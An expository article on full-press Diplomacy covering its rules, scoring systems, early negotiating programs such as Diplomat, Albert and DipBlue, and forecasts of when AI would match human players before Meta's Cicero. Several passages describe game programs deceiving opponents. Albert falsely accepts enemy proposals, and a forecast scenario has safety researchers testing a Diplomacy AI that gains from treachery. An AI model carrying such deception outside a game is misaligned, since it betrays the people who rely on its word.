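# Full-press Diplomacy: what was expected of AI before 2022, what Cicero achieved, and how later language models play

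## The rules of Diplomacy and how play is scored

Diplomacy is a board game of negotiation and war for seven players. Allan B. Calhamer designed it in 1954 and first sold it in 1959, and people now play it in person, by email and on websites. The board is a map of Europe at the start of the twentieth century. Each player controls one great power, and before every move the players meet privately in small groups to make deals, which they are free to break. Researchers have written programs for the game since the 1980s. Full press, the version in which players talk privately and freely, interested them most and was the hardest for them. In 2022 Cicero, a system from Meta, reached human-level results in full press.

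### The board and the turn

The powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centers, the territories players fight over. In Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the official rulebook, every power starts with three centers and three units, except Russia, which starts with four of each. The other twelve centers start empty. A unit is an army, which moves on land, or a fleet, which moves at sea and along coasts. Once a year, after the autumn turn, players add or disband units to match the number of centers they hold. A player who holds 18 centers, a majority, after an autumn turn wins.

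Each turn begins with discussion, which lasts half an hour on the first turn and fifteen minutes on later ones. Players may bargain, threaten, spread rumors, eavesdrop or sign documents, but none of it binds them. Each player then secretly writes one order per unit, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army. Players retreat beaten units, and build or disband units, without further discussion. The game uses no dice, so the only luck is in the draw that decides who plays which power.

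Players reveal their orders simultaneously, so each has to guess what the other six have written. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) point out that a player who always makes the same choice in a given position is easy to exploit, so good play needs some randomness. They also estimate that the players' orders on a single turn can combine in 10^21 to 10^64 legal ways, whereas a chess player chooses among fewer than 100 moves.

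### A small battle

All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a province, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. A unit can support another by giving up its own move to add its strength to the other's. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Cicero, includes a sample message in which Austria asks Italy for support into Bohemia. If a German army were there without support of its own, an Austrian unit could push it out with Italy's support but not alone.

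1. Austria orders its army from Vienna to Bohemia, alone. The attack has strength 1 and so does the defense. Nothing moves.
2. Austria gives the same order, and Italy's army in Tyrolia, which borders Bohemia, supports it. The attack now has strength 2 against 1. Austria takes Bohemia, and the German army must retreat or disband.
3. Italy promises the support and then orders its army to do something else. Austria is back to 1 against 1, and the attack fails.

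Italy can harm Austria more by attacking than by staying idle. Tyrolia also borders Trieste, one of Austria's own supply centers. If Austria has left Trieste empty because it trusts Italy, the army that was supposed to help can move in. If Italy holds Trieste at the end of an autumn turn, Austria loses the center and Italy gains it. Players call this kind of betrayal a stab.

Italy also gives something up by keeping its word, since its army spends the turn helping another player. It will therefore usually want a favor back, and in the same sample exchange it asks for support into Bulgaria. Much of the talk in Diplomacy is trade of this sort, and often one side has to deliver first and hope the other follows through.

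A third power can also decide a contest between two others. In an example from Anthony and colleagues, France and Germany each order an army into Burgundy, from Paris and Munich. The forces are equal, so they "bounce" and neither gets in. If France adds support from its army in Marseilles, it wins 2 to 1. But an Italian attack on Marseilles from Piedmont cuts that support, even if the attack fails, so the armies bounce again and Germany keeps France out.

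A lie can do damage without any attack. In an example from Renegade Game Studios, a Russian player tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. Germany has ordered its army from Berlin into Prussia and its fleet from Kiel into Berlin. Neither can move, because the Russian army blocks the German army, which in turn blocks the fleet.

Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that equal forces block each other so often that players need temporary allies to make progress. But only one player can reach 18 centers, so each ally has some reason to break the alliance eventually and knows that the other does too.

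### How much the players may say

Players call communication "press", and the amount allowed changes the game a great deal. The hobby website vDiplomacy treats full press, in which any player can send a private message to any other, as the standard form. Seven players can hold 21 two-way conversations, and each player sees only six of them. In public press, everyone reads every message. No-press games, also called gunboat, allow no messages. "Rulebook press" is full press with no messages during retreats and builds, a restriction that Cicero's games followed.

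No-press players still communicate through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) lists some of the conventions. Players can propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit, or a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. Where a site accepts impossible orders, players can also use those as messages. For example, if Russia orders a unit in distant St. Petersburg to support an English army moving from Paris to London, France might take it as a suggestion to attack England. These signals are crude and visible to every player.

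Programs can also negotiate in formal languages, which allow more than silence but less than free conversation. The best known is the language of DAIDE, the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, a framework that hobbyists and researchers used to connect their programs to a common game server. *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* (2010) arranges the language in levels, each including the ones below it. Level 0 is no press, level 10 covers peace and alliances, level 20 adds proposals for specific orders, level 30 allows arrangements with several parts, and level 40 lets players divide up supply centers. Paquette and colleagues count 14 levels, numbered up to 130. A program can interpret a level 20 offer exactly because it contains no slang or hints. This makes negotiation far easier to program but excludes much of what people do when they talk.

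Games that allow free-text negotiation can still limit the number of messages. In Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a 2025 project in which language models play each other, each power may send at most five messages per negotiation phase, private or public.

### Five minutes or two days

Time matters almost as much as the kind of press. The official schedule allows fifteen minutes for negotiation and up to five for writing orders each turn, so a four-hour session has room for about eleven turns, or fewer counting the time needed to resolve orders.

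Online games run both faster and slower. On webDiplomacy, the site where Cicero played, a moderator in the forum thread *GR for Live/Hybrid games?* defines live games as those with 5 to 30 minutes per phase and non-live games as those with phases of an hour or more. In another thread, *Live game settings* (2020), a regular named Claesar says 5 minutes is normal for live games without press and 7 or 10 for full press. The blitz league that Cicero entered was fast even by that standard, allowing 5 minutes of negotiation per turn, or 50 seconds for each of the six other players if divided equally. Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908, after at most sixteen turns with negotiation, and Bakhtin and colleagues report that the format let players finish within two hours.

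At the slow end, games on the website Backstabbr may process orders every day or two. The opening turn lasts a week by default so that players can make first contact. At that pace, sixteen turns would take at least three weeks. Players have time to write long letters, compare their neighbors' stories, and come back the next day with questions. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that longer formats could be a harder test for a program because people negotiate in more detail. Good results in blitz games are therefore weaker evidence of a program's skill in slow games than in fast ones.

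### Wins, draws and the equal share

The older official rules, such as Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), allow only two endings. Either a player reaches 18 centers, which players call a solo, or the survivors agree to a draw and share it equally. The 2023 edition adds games that stop at a turn limit or a time limit, where the player with the most centers wins. Paquette and colleagues collected more than 150,000 online games, of which about 40% ended in a solo and 60% in a draw.

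A solo normally takes all the points. For everything else organizers need a scoring system, and *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) names two as the most common. Draw-size scoring splits the points equally among the survivors, however large or small they are. Sum-of-squares scoring, which Cicero's games used, gives player *i*, who holds *C_i* centers, this share:

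$$s_i = \frac{C_i^2}{C_1^2 + C_2^2 + \dots + C_7^2}$$

Some events instead score a draw in simple proportion to centers. Here is how an invented game would come out, if it stopped with five players alive:

| Centers held | Sum of squares | Proportional | Draw-size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 51.8% | 35.3% | 20% |
| 8 | 23.0% | 23.5% | 20% |
| 6 | 12.9% | 17.6% | 20% |
| 5 | 9.0% | 14.7% | 20% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 8.8% | 20% |
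| 0 (two players) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scoring system affects how people play. Under draw-size scoring, the player with 3 centers scores as much as the leader and mainly needs to survive, while the leader would gain by eliminating someone before the draw. Under sum of squares, the leader wants more centers, preferably from a larger rival. Taking one from the player with 8 would raise the leader's score to 58.7%, compared with 56.7% for taking one from the player with 3. *Tournament Scoring Part 3 Draw Size* (2020), a post on a players' blog, notes that draw-size scoring leaves many ties in a tournament table. Organizers may break them with a bonus for centers, but then grabbing centers can become as important as the result.

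All three scoring systems divide exactly 100% among the seven players in each game. If seven equally good players draw their powers at random, each has an expected score of 1/7, or about 14.3% (the equal share). *DipLLM* (2025), a paper on training a language model to play Diplomacy, uses this as the break-even score for one program playing against six copies of another.

A fair evaluation needs the random draw because the powers are not equally strong. In the games Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won outright 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%, so a program that always played Turkey would look better than it was.

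A strong player lowers everyone else's average score. If one player averages 25%, the other six average 12.5%, so that player scores twice the opponents' average but only 1.75 times the equal share. A single game is also weak evidence of a player's skill. For a player whose true average is the equal share, the standard deviation of one game's score can be as high as 35 percentage points, which is the figure when every game ends in a solo. Over 40 independent games, the standard error of the average could still be about 5.5 points.

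### Some terms from machine learning

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, which also lets it write. Cicero's language model was trained first on text from the internet and then on messages from human Diplomacy games.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Paquette and colleagues rewarded their program for each center gained, penalized it for each one lost, and gave it 34 points for a solo.

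A program can produce the games for such training through self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods approach a strategy that nobody can beat on average. That guarantee does not apply to games where a program needs human partners.

### Four standards of performance

Reports that an AI "can play Diplomacy" may refer to very different achievements.

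The lowest standard of play is finishing a game with legal orders. A program has to know the map and write orders in the right form, but if an order is illegal, the unit holds and the game goes on. Legal play isn't evidence of skill. When Paquette and colleagues put one copy of DipNet, their program trained on human moves, at a table with six players that chose legal orders at random, DipNet won all 1,000 games.

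A program matches average online players if it scores about the equal share, 14.3%, over many games against ordinary users of a site. Its score depends heavily on who those users are and on the format. Scoring 14.3% against six copies of itself is not evidence of skill, because any program would do the same.

A program matches experts if it holds the equal share when the other six players are experts. No official line separates experts from other players, so researchers tend to rely on ratings, rankings or the judgment of strong players. "Human-level", the phrase in the title of the Cicero paper, covers both this standard and the previous one. Bakhtin and colleagues based the claim on Cicero's average score and ranking in a league with players of mixed skill. Those results are good evidence that Cicero was better than the league's typical player, but less direct evidence of how it would do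 against six experts. For no-press play, Brown and colleagues use the stronger term "expert-level" for a program from the same year.

The highest standard is to beat the best players, as chess and Go programs did when they defeated world champions. In Diplomacy, that would mean scoring clearly above the equal share against the strongest players available, in a format they take seriously. The world championship gives an idea of who those players might be, but it would be a poor test by itself. Under NADF's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024), only the top 21 qualifiers compete for the title, and players add their best two scores from three qualifying rounds to their score in a fourth, so three results decide the champion. A program would need to play far more games than that against the same people to show that it was better than them.

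## Negotiating programs from 1988 to 2018

In *Challenges in Multi-Player Gaming by Computers*, Danny Loeb repeats a legend that the first postal game of Diplomacy, in 1963, included a computer player, which was eliminated in the third game year. In 1982 the publisher Avalon Hill sold a computer version, but it mostly refereed games between people and could barely play. Loeb, who was working on his own program in Bordeaux in the early 1990s, thought the first serious attempt was Diplomat, from the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Three programmers worked on it for three years and wrote more than 10,000 lines of code.

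### Diplomat

Diplomat's designers organized it like a government. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) describes five modules, named after a prime minister, a defense ministry, a foreign office, a military headquarters and an intelligence service. Their roles roughly matched their names, and the Foreign Office handled negotiation. *Diplomat, an Agent in a Multi Agent Environment* (1988) reports that the program also tracked relations between the other players to watch for dangerous coalitions.

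Diplomat negotiated in a formal language with four kinds of message: declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. The messages read like stiff English. *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989) gives one example in which England suggests a cooperation agreement with France against Germany, and another in which Turkey tells Russia that Turkey will attack Serbia with Russia's help and that Russia will move from Warsaw to Galicia.

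The program treated these two messages differently. The English one is a general suggestion, and it makes little sense to spend much computing time on the details of an alliance that may never happen. Diplomat therefore used quick rules of thumb and kept talking if there was some hope of profit. The Turkish message names particular actions, so Diplomat gave it a fuller evaluation:

1. It filled in whatever the message had left out.
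2. It searched for a plan that fitted the suggestion. The plan had to contain every order that the message named and none that it ruled out. For a vaguer aim, such as helping Turkey into Serbia, it needed at least one order that served the aim.
3. It estimated what the plan would gain or cost each side, and compared that with other plans.
4. It then accepted and recorded the agreement, refused, ignored the message, asked for more detail or sent back a better suggestion.

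The new plan had to keep any details the two sides had already settled, unless the latest message contradicted them. Kraus and her co-authors took this rule from human negotiators, who assume that agreed details stand until someone reopens them.

Diplomat also had a "personality", with settings for aggressiveness, loyalty and willingness to take risks, which could change during a game. It tried to estimate the same traits in its opponents from their messages and moves. Because no agreement was binding, a generous offer from a disloyal player might be worth less than a modest one from a loyal player.

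Kraus and colleagues tested Diplomat over 100 seasons (moves, not games) and concluded that it played better than an experienced human. Many of its opponents failed to guess which player was the program. It could evaluate more than 70% of the suggestions it received and asked for more detail about the rest. It signed 63 agreements and correctly predicted in 92% of them whether its ally intended to keep the deal.

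But 100 seasons is only about six games of the length Cicero later played, and over six games luck alone could move a player's average score by 14 percentage points, about as much as the equal share. The paper doesn't report the opponents' scores or ratings, or how many agreements allies broke. If they broke very few, a program that always predicted loyalty would have done about as well. So Diplomat may have been a strong player, but the published tests can't establish it.

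### Why tactics were not enough

Loeb's program, the Bordeaux Diplomat, started from tactics instead. Loeb thought, on theoretical grounds, that tactics alone would not settle Diplomacy, and used the game of Nim to explain why. In Nim, players take turns removing one or more stones from a single pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose three people are playing and two piles remain, one with a single stone and the other with two. The player to move cannot win but can decide who does. If that player takes the single stone, the next player takes the other two and wins. If the player takes one stone from the larger pile, the next player must take one of the two remaining stones, and the third player takes the last one and wins.

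In a two-player game, a program can in principle work out the value of a position by assuming that both players play well. That assumption doesn't settle the result here, because the player to move has two options that are equally bad for them. The result depends on whom that player likes, trusts or wants to punish, and the other two have good reason to talk to them about it. Loeb argues that nearly all sufficiently large three-player games contain this problem, and Diplomacy has seven players.

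The Bordeaux Diplomat therefore had two parts. A negotiator would choose allies and make agreements, with no information about the map or the rules. It would query a strategic core, which had the map but no information about which country the program was playing. The core started with one set of orders, changed some of them at random and kept a change if it improved the position, making large changes early and smaller ones later. It could also follow restrictions from the negotiator, such as a promise to stay out of a province.

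The core looked only one round of moves ahead, since orders can combine in so many ways that searching two rounds seemed hopeless. This is a serious limitation for a negotiator. If Italy supports Austria now in return for help next year, the search ends before Austria returns the favor. The program can account for that help only if its general rules for judging positions happen to capture it.

Loeb's article leaves the negotiator for later work. On its own, the core was good at surviving but not at winning. People in blind tests still could not distinguish it from a human player. This weakens one of the claims for Diplomat, because passing for human is not good evidence of negotiating skill if a program with no negotiator can do it.

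Loeb also found games against people a poor way to test a negotiator. People had strong opinions about computers, and those opinions affected whom they allied with more than anything that happened on the board. Anonymous games without messages solved that problem but removed the negotiation. Games between copies of one program were also a poor test, because a copy would suggest the moves the program already ranked highest, and the program would then rate it an intelligent partner and ally with it. Loeb wanted programs by different people to play each other many times, and for that they needed a common language.

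### What a formal language could say

Loeb deliberately left natural language out. Understanding it was a separate and difficult field, and the Bordeaux project was about negotiation. Its formal language later became the basis for the one that DAIDE used. Take the trade from the last section, in which Italy supports Austria into Bohemia and wants support into Bulgaria in return. If Austria has an army in Serbia and Italy has one in Greece, Austria could send Italy this proposal:

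```
PRP (AND (XDO ((ITA AMY TYR) SUP (AUS AMY VIE) MTO BOH))
         (XDO ((AUS AMY SER) SUP (ITA AMY GRE) MTO BUL)))
```

In plain English, the message means "I propose that your army in Tyrolia supports my army from Vienna to Bohemia, and that my army in Serbia supports your army from Greece to Bulgaria." PRP marks a proposal, XDO an order that someone will give, SUP a support and MTO a move. AND joins the two orders, so Italy must accept or reject them together. Italy can also reply that the matter is none of Austria's business, or that it doesn't understand the proposal.

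The upper levels of the language also let a player make a threat, ask another to explain a broken promise, apologize, or admit to owing a favor. A player can forward someone else's message too, but the recipient can't be sure it is genuine. Loeb reported that the earlier Bordeaux language could express nearly all the concepts in real negotiation transcripts, but not, for example, that the weather was sunny.

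Still, people do more than exchange concepts. A player who has just attacked an ally may need to write three careful paragraphs to explain why it happened and why it won't happen again. In DAIDE's language, the apology is a single token, SRY. A player can ask why another believes something, but the answers are mostly further facts, a refusal, or a token meaning that the position on the board suggests it. The language has no jokes, flattery, half-promises or changes of tone. The specification sets aside level 8000 for free text, where a message can be any string of characters, but it includes nothing to help programs understand one.

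Even in a formal language, two programs could accept the same treaty and mean quite different things by it. The specification describes its own definition of "peace" as vague, so each programmer had to decide what would break it. *Coding Press*, a set of programming notes last revised in 2013, explains that a program called Albert treated it as an act of war if a partner moved into a province that held one of Albert's units or supply centers, or into certain provinces bordering those centers. Any such breach canceled every other agreement with that player. An alliance, by contrast, imposed no obligations on its members.

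### Albert and DipBlue

Albert could propose peace, alliances against a single enemy, demilitarized provinces and supports. It could interpret packages like the one above but did not produce them. It recorded which words each other program could interpret. It sent nothing new to a player until earlier proposals concerning that player had been dealt with, partly to avoid flooding humans with messages. It also delayed its messages to seem more human.

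Albert lied only by sometimes accepting an enemy's proposal that it would honestly have refused. It began each game with a random tendency to do this. It was always honest with allies and neutrals, and it never made a deceitful proposal of its own. A human planning a stab, by contrast, often lies to an ally who has left a border open.

Most programs of the period didn't try to negotiate. Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis (2015) observe in *DipBlue* that the majority relied instead on search and complicated rules for choosing moves. Their own program, DipBlue, offered peace treaties, formed alliances, suggested moves to its allies and kept a simple estimate of how far it could trust the other players. Diplomat had the same features in the 1980s, and neither program needed to understand ordinary English.

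### The negotiation competition

None of this work showed clearly how much negotiating helped, because a program that negotiates may beat one that does not by having better tactics. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest for programs that bargain, dealt with this problem when it added Diplomacy in 2017. *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (2018), by Dave de Jonge and colleagues, describes the first two editions of the Diplomacy contest.

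Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of a player. The tactics came from D-Brane, a program by de Jonge and Carles Sierra that had separate components for choosing moves and for making deals. The organizers could then compare each entry with the same tactical engine playing without negotiation. If the entry scored higher, the deals were the likely reason. The programs exchanged structured offers, so no entry could fail by misreading a sentence.

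No entry did significantly better than the silent engine in either year. The 2018 challenge ended with no winner, according to *BANDANA*, IIIA-CSIC's web page for a software framework for Diplomacy programs that negotiate.

De Jonge and colleagues tested whether deals matter when programs play each other, and found evidence that coalitions and coordinated moves were still essential. This counts against the explanation that the programs had little to gain from deals. The entries could have gained from cooperating but failed to do so.

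This is stronger evidence for pessimism than anything earlier. Loeb's program used a one-round search and Diplomat used rules of thumb, so negotiation might still have worked once the tactics were good enough. Here the entrants had a competent tactical engine and an unambiguous language, and they still got no clear benefit from negotiating. Finding a good deal was hard in itself, because the value of a joint attack depends on what the five other players do, and they may be making deals too.

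The result is only limited evidence of what was possible. A deal takes two programs, so even a good negotiator can gain little at a table of poor ones, and the competition tested only what its entrants had managed to build. IIIA-CSIC also reports that the 2019 challenge did have winners, Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita. That was progress by the competition's own standard, but the challenge did not test programs against people.

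### Bad deals and misunderstood sentences

A program for full press has to work out which agreements are worth making, and it has to discuss them in ordinary language with people who hint, ramble and change their minds. Nearly all the work from Diplomat to the 2018 challenge was on the first problem. The designers had mostly chosen not to attempt conversation in ordinary language, so their programs should not be counted as thirty years of failed attempts at it.

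The record of these programs suggests that better language software alone would not have been enough by 2018. With a perfect translator, one of that year's entries could have interpreted every human offer but would still have been poor at choosing which ones to accept.

The two problems do overlap in one respect, which makes the outlook for games with people a little less bleak. Loeb pointed out that when allies exchange suggestions, they are in effect searching the possible moves together. A program that understood people could borrow ideas from partners who already knew how to plan a joint attack, and would only have to recognize which ideas were good, but the competition entries had no such partners.

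## What was predicted before November 2022

By 2018, negotiating programs had done poorly enough to justify pessimism about full press, but very few people wrote down when they expected the problem to be solved. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, predicted expert-level play in 2025 in an essay he wrote in August 2021. Researchers who treated the game as hard in those years usually gave no date, and the best-known description of it as nearly impossible comes from Meta's announcement of Cicero in November 2022.

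### Kokotajlo's date

Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 Looks Like" tells a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. He began with the technology of 2021, guessed what the next year would bring, and built each later year on the one before. In the story, AI systems reach the level of human experts at Diplomacy in 2025.

This was a bold guess. When the essay came out, hardly anyone except researchers and a few hobbyists had talked to an AI, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about Kokotajlo's next big forecast. With every available trick, a language model could add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time.

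Kokotajlo explained the reasoning in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. In the 2010s researchers had trained agents to play games by reinforcement learning, while language models had developed separately. Kokotajlo expected developers to combine the two by training language models on games, and he picked Diplomacy because it seemed like a game a language model could learn. In the essay's scenario, developers in 2025 also lose interest in bigger models and turn to "making them run longer in bureaucracies of various designs before giving answers". A bureaucracy here means several copies of a model that call on each other and review each other's work. Safety researchers in the scenario set up situations in which a Diplomacy program could gain from treachery, then argue about the confusing results.

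Kokotajlo had an argument for the milestone but a much weaker one for the year. Kokotajlo gave the date as part of a story, without a probability, and told Collier that anyone who tells a whole story will get a lot of it wrong.

Looking back in 2026, Kokotajlo thought the essay was right that capable AI agents would start to appear in 2025 but "totally wrong" about how, because developers had trained them on math, coding and web research instead of games. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that Cicero had arrived early, in 2022, but called it "kind of cheating" because it matched people only when they did not know they were playing a program. As Kokotajlo remembered it, Meta kept Cicero anonymous because the company's tests suggested that people who knew it was a program could trick it into giving up its resources. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's creators, gave a different reason on the podcast No Priors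 in 2023. Brown said that people behave very differently toward a known bot, and that the team did not want its games to become a Turing test, in which players try to find out whether they are talking to a machine. Brown's account is first-hand, but Kokotajlo's main point doesn't depend on the motive, since Cicero's results do come from games with people who had not been told.

Kokotajlo's essay predicted that AI would play Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. Astral Codex Ten counts the date as one of the essay's few errors, since AI "first beat humans at Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025". On that reading, Kokotajlo expected a wait of roughly three and a half to four and a half years, and it took 15 months. But Cicero's league had players of mixed skill, and beating the typical player doesn't refute a forecast about matching experts. The forecast was clearly too late only if "as good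 as experts" and "human-level" mean the same thing.

Kokotajlo's prediction was also one person's view, and probably not a typical one. Collier remarks that few people in 2021 were predicting the AI revenues that Kokotajlo did. If someone that bullish chose 2025, many others might have chosen a later year, but they didn't publish predictions, so this is a guess.

### The expert surveys

The obvious place to look for a wider range of opinion is the survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones. They received 352 responses, from 21% of the people they contacted. The list had 32 milestones, including folding laundry, winning at Angry Birds and writing a bestseller, but not Diplomacy. These are the closest:

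| Milestone | Respondents | Median wait from 2016 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 3.6 years | early 2020 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 24 | 6 years | mid-2022 |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 31 | 8.2 years | second half of 2024 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 38 | 9.8 years | spring 2026 |
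| Give good answers to factual questions that have no definite answer | 47 | 10 years | mid-2026 |
| Explain a machine's moves in any computer game it plays well | 38 | 10.2 years | second half of 2026 |

To get these medians, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the point where the average reached 50%. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, because people gave different answers when asked for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening than when asked for its chance of happening within, for example, ten years. They had no good way to tell which wording produced better forecasts, so they averaged the two.

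A full-press program has to deal with hidden plans, as in poker, and keep up a long conversation on a narrow subject, as in phone banking. If it needs both skills, it can't arrive before the later of the two, so the survey would suggest about 2024 or later. This estimate is very rough. Diplomacy is harder than phone banking in that players plot against each other, but bank customers may ask about a wider range of things. Still, the respondents expected all the conversational milestones within about ten years, compared with 43 years for research mathematics.

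*Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports that machine learning researchers surveyed in late 2019 expected several near-term milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. Their overall forecast for human-level machine intelligence, a 50% chance by 2060, was similar to the earlier one. Expert forecasts for specific tasks had therefore already become more optimistic before Kokotajlo wrote the essay.

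### A question on Metaculus

On July 13, 2022, five weeks before Cicero's first league game, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question about Diplomacy itself, *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022). The question has two problems as evidence of earlier expectations, despite its ideal opening date.

One difference is the standard of play. "Superhuman" suggests a program that beats the best players, not just average ones, so a person could have expected human-level play in 2023 and superhuman play in 2035 without contradiction.

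The other is timing. In 2025, the median forecast among 98 forecasters was November 26, 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2025 to September 2028. Around November 2025, Metaculus showed 101 forecasters and a median of July 11, 2027, more than seven months later than the earlier one. All of these figures come from well after Cicero, so they can't show what people expected in July 2022. They do show that Cicero had not settled the question, which Metaculus still listed as open three years after Cicero's league games.

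### Researchers who left conversation for later

Research papers from these years show more about which problem people chose than about when they expected to solve the others. DipNet's designers said in 2019 that they were starting with the silent game to work on its mechanics first, without the complexity of natural language. Loeb had made much the same choice in the early 1990s. The choice implies that conversation was harder, but not how much harder, since a researcher might put off a problem because it looks decades away or because the simpler version is a sensible place to start.

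In 2020, and again in Nature in 2021, Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2016 survey, and his colleagues argued more broadly that AI researchers should pay more attention to cooperation, including cooperation between machines and people. Full press is a good example of what they had in mind, because the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. But their argument was about what to work on, and it isn't evidence that they expected a long wait.

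At least one person was openly optimistic. In June 2020, someone, evidently the blogger Gwern Branwen, responded to a new program for the silent game by writing that full-press agents "surely can't be too much more difficult given NLM [neural language model] progress". The writer quoted this remark after Cicero's release, in the LessWrong discussion *Meta AI announces Cicero*, and mentioned having been at work in 2020 on "The Scaling Hypothesis", which is an essay by Branwen. It proposes that AI would keep improving a great deal as developers used larger models, more data and more computing power.

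The remark doesn't include a year either, and "too much more difficult" could still mean a long time. But it suggests that not everyone considered the problem remote. In 2020, a well-informed outsider looked at a program that still lost to people at Diplomacy without conversation, and concluded that the version with conversation would not be much harder.

Branwen also pointed out that this kind of forecast is difficult because Diplomacy is a niche game with little commercial value, so the date depends heavily on whether a large laboratory chooses to fund the work. Branwen was mainly surprised, as far as timing went, that Meta had funded it for so long. A forecaster in 2021 could have judged the technology perfectly and still have been wrong by years because nobody applied it to Diplomacy. Researchers also tend not to publish their failures, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a problem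 has been neglected or several teams have tried and failed to solve it.

### Memories and publicity

Meta (2022) wrote in its November 22 post announcing Cicero that people had viewed Diplomacy for decades as a "near-impossible grand challenge in AI". The post cites no earlier source for the phrase. The news site Freethink repeated it in *Diplomacy game AI can negotiate, form alliances, and persuade people*, first crediting Meta and later presenting it as the game's long-standing reputation. The article adds no independent evidence, so the two pages count as one source.

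The phrase doesn't fit the history of the programs very well, since hardly anyone before 2019 had attempted the full game in ordinary language. Meta also had an obvious interest in saying that people had thought its achievement almost impossible.

On No Priors, Brown described looking for a new game in 2019, having recently finished a series of poker programs that beat professionals. OpenAI had just released GPT-2, a language model that Brown found "mind blowing", and programs had beaten strong players at the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Colleagues suggested the card game Hanabi, the party game Werewolf and the board game Settlers of Catan, but Brown thought five people could crack Catan in a year. The team wanted the hardest game it could find, one that would need fundamentally new techniques. An AI that negotiated with people in natural language "really just felt like science fiction".

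Brown described a risk here and did not give a timetable. The team's decision to pursue the project is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of "science fiction", because researchers at a company don't normally spend years on a project they consider hopeless. In Brown's summary, the idea still felt like science fiction but seemed worth pursuing.

Branwen wrote in *Meta AI announces Cicero* that in 2019 the researchers had expected to need until 2029, and later in the discussion that they had predicted "at least a decade". This may well be right, but Branwen gave no source and used it to argue that believers in scaling had made better forecasts than the people doing the work. In an online comment after the announcement, another researcher in the field recalled expecting to wait only a few more years.

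The team doubted Cicero's language until the league games began. Brown remembered worrying that players would identify Cicero within five games, or even two, and that everyone in the small community would then start testing each other for signs of a bot. The team hoped to get perhaps ten useful games first. This is a fairly concrete sign that the people who knew the system best did not trust it to pass as a person for long, though it isn't a forecast of the year AI would succeed.

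The people reporting these memories all knew the outcome, which could bias them in either direction. Someone who built the system has reason to remember the problem as harder than it seemed, because that makes the achievement more impressive, while an onlooker may remember it as easier, because few people like having been surprised. One commenter in *On the Diplomacy AI*, another LessWrong discussion, wrote that their view of the world had "barely updated", since they already knew from a video about strategy games that cooperation works well.

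In an exchange about Cicero, neither Branwen nor another commenter was surprised by the result, but they disagreed about what explained it. Branwen, who could point to a remark from 2020, saw Cicero as roughly what scaling should have produced. The other commenter credited the people who had combined several specialized components by hand, and for that reason found the result "not particularly unexpected".

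### The argument for a long wait

The various statements of difficulty add up to an argument with four premises:

1. To win at full press, a program must get human players to trust it.
2. To get their trust, it must converse freely, in messages that fit the board.
3. To converse like that, it must understand language almost as well as a person does.
4. AI was still far from understanding language that well.

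The conclusion depends on all four premises, so someone in 2021 who was 80% sure of each, given the ones before it, should have been only about 41% sure that all four were true. That person might still have expected a long wait, because programs were poor at choosing deals and better conversation would not have fixed that.

The rules support the first premise, since players need allies and no promise is binding, and strong players confirm it from experience. Andrew Goff, a champion who joined the Cicero team, and Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, both discussed it in an article quoted in *Meta AI announces Cicero*. Goff had come to believe that lying is usually counterproductive, because a player caught lying will struggle to find allies. Nolen said that even a player with all the right tactics can't win if nobody will work with them. Both were talking about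 people, and neither said how soon a program could do the same.

The best evidence against the premise in 2020 was a program that could not talk. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press* (2020) reports that it ranked in the top 2% of human players in anonymous games on a popular website, and that an expert could not find a way to exploit it even over repeated games. Tactics could clearly take a program far, but nobody else in those games could talk either. In full press, six people could spend every turn arranging to attack a silent program, so the result weakens the premise less than it might seem to. Anonymity is probably a better objection. Nolen's point was partly about reputations that follow players from one tournament to the next, and a player in an anonymous online game starts with no reputation.

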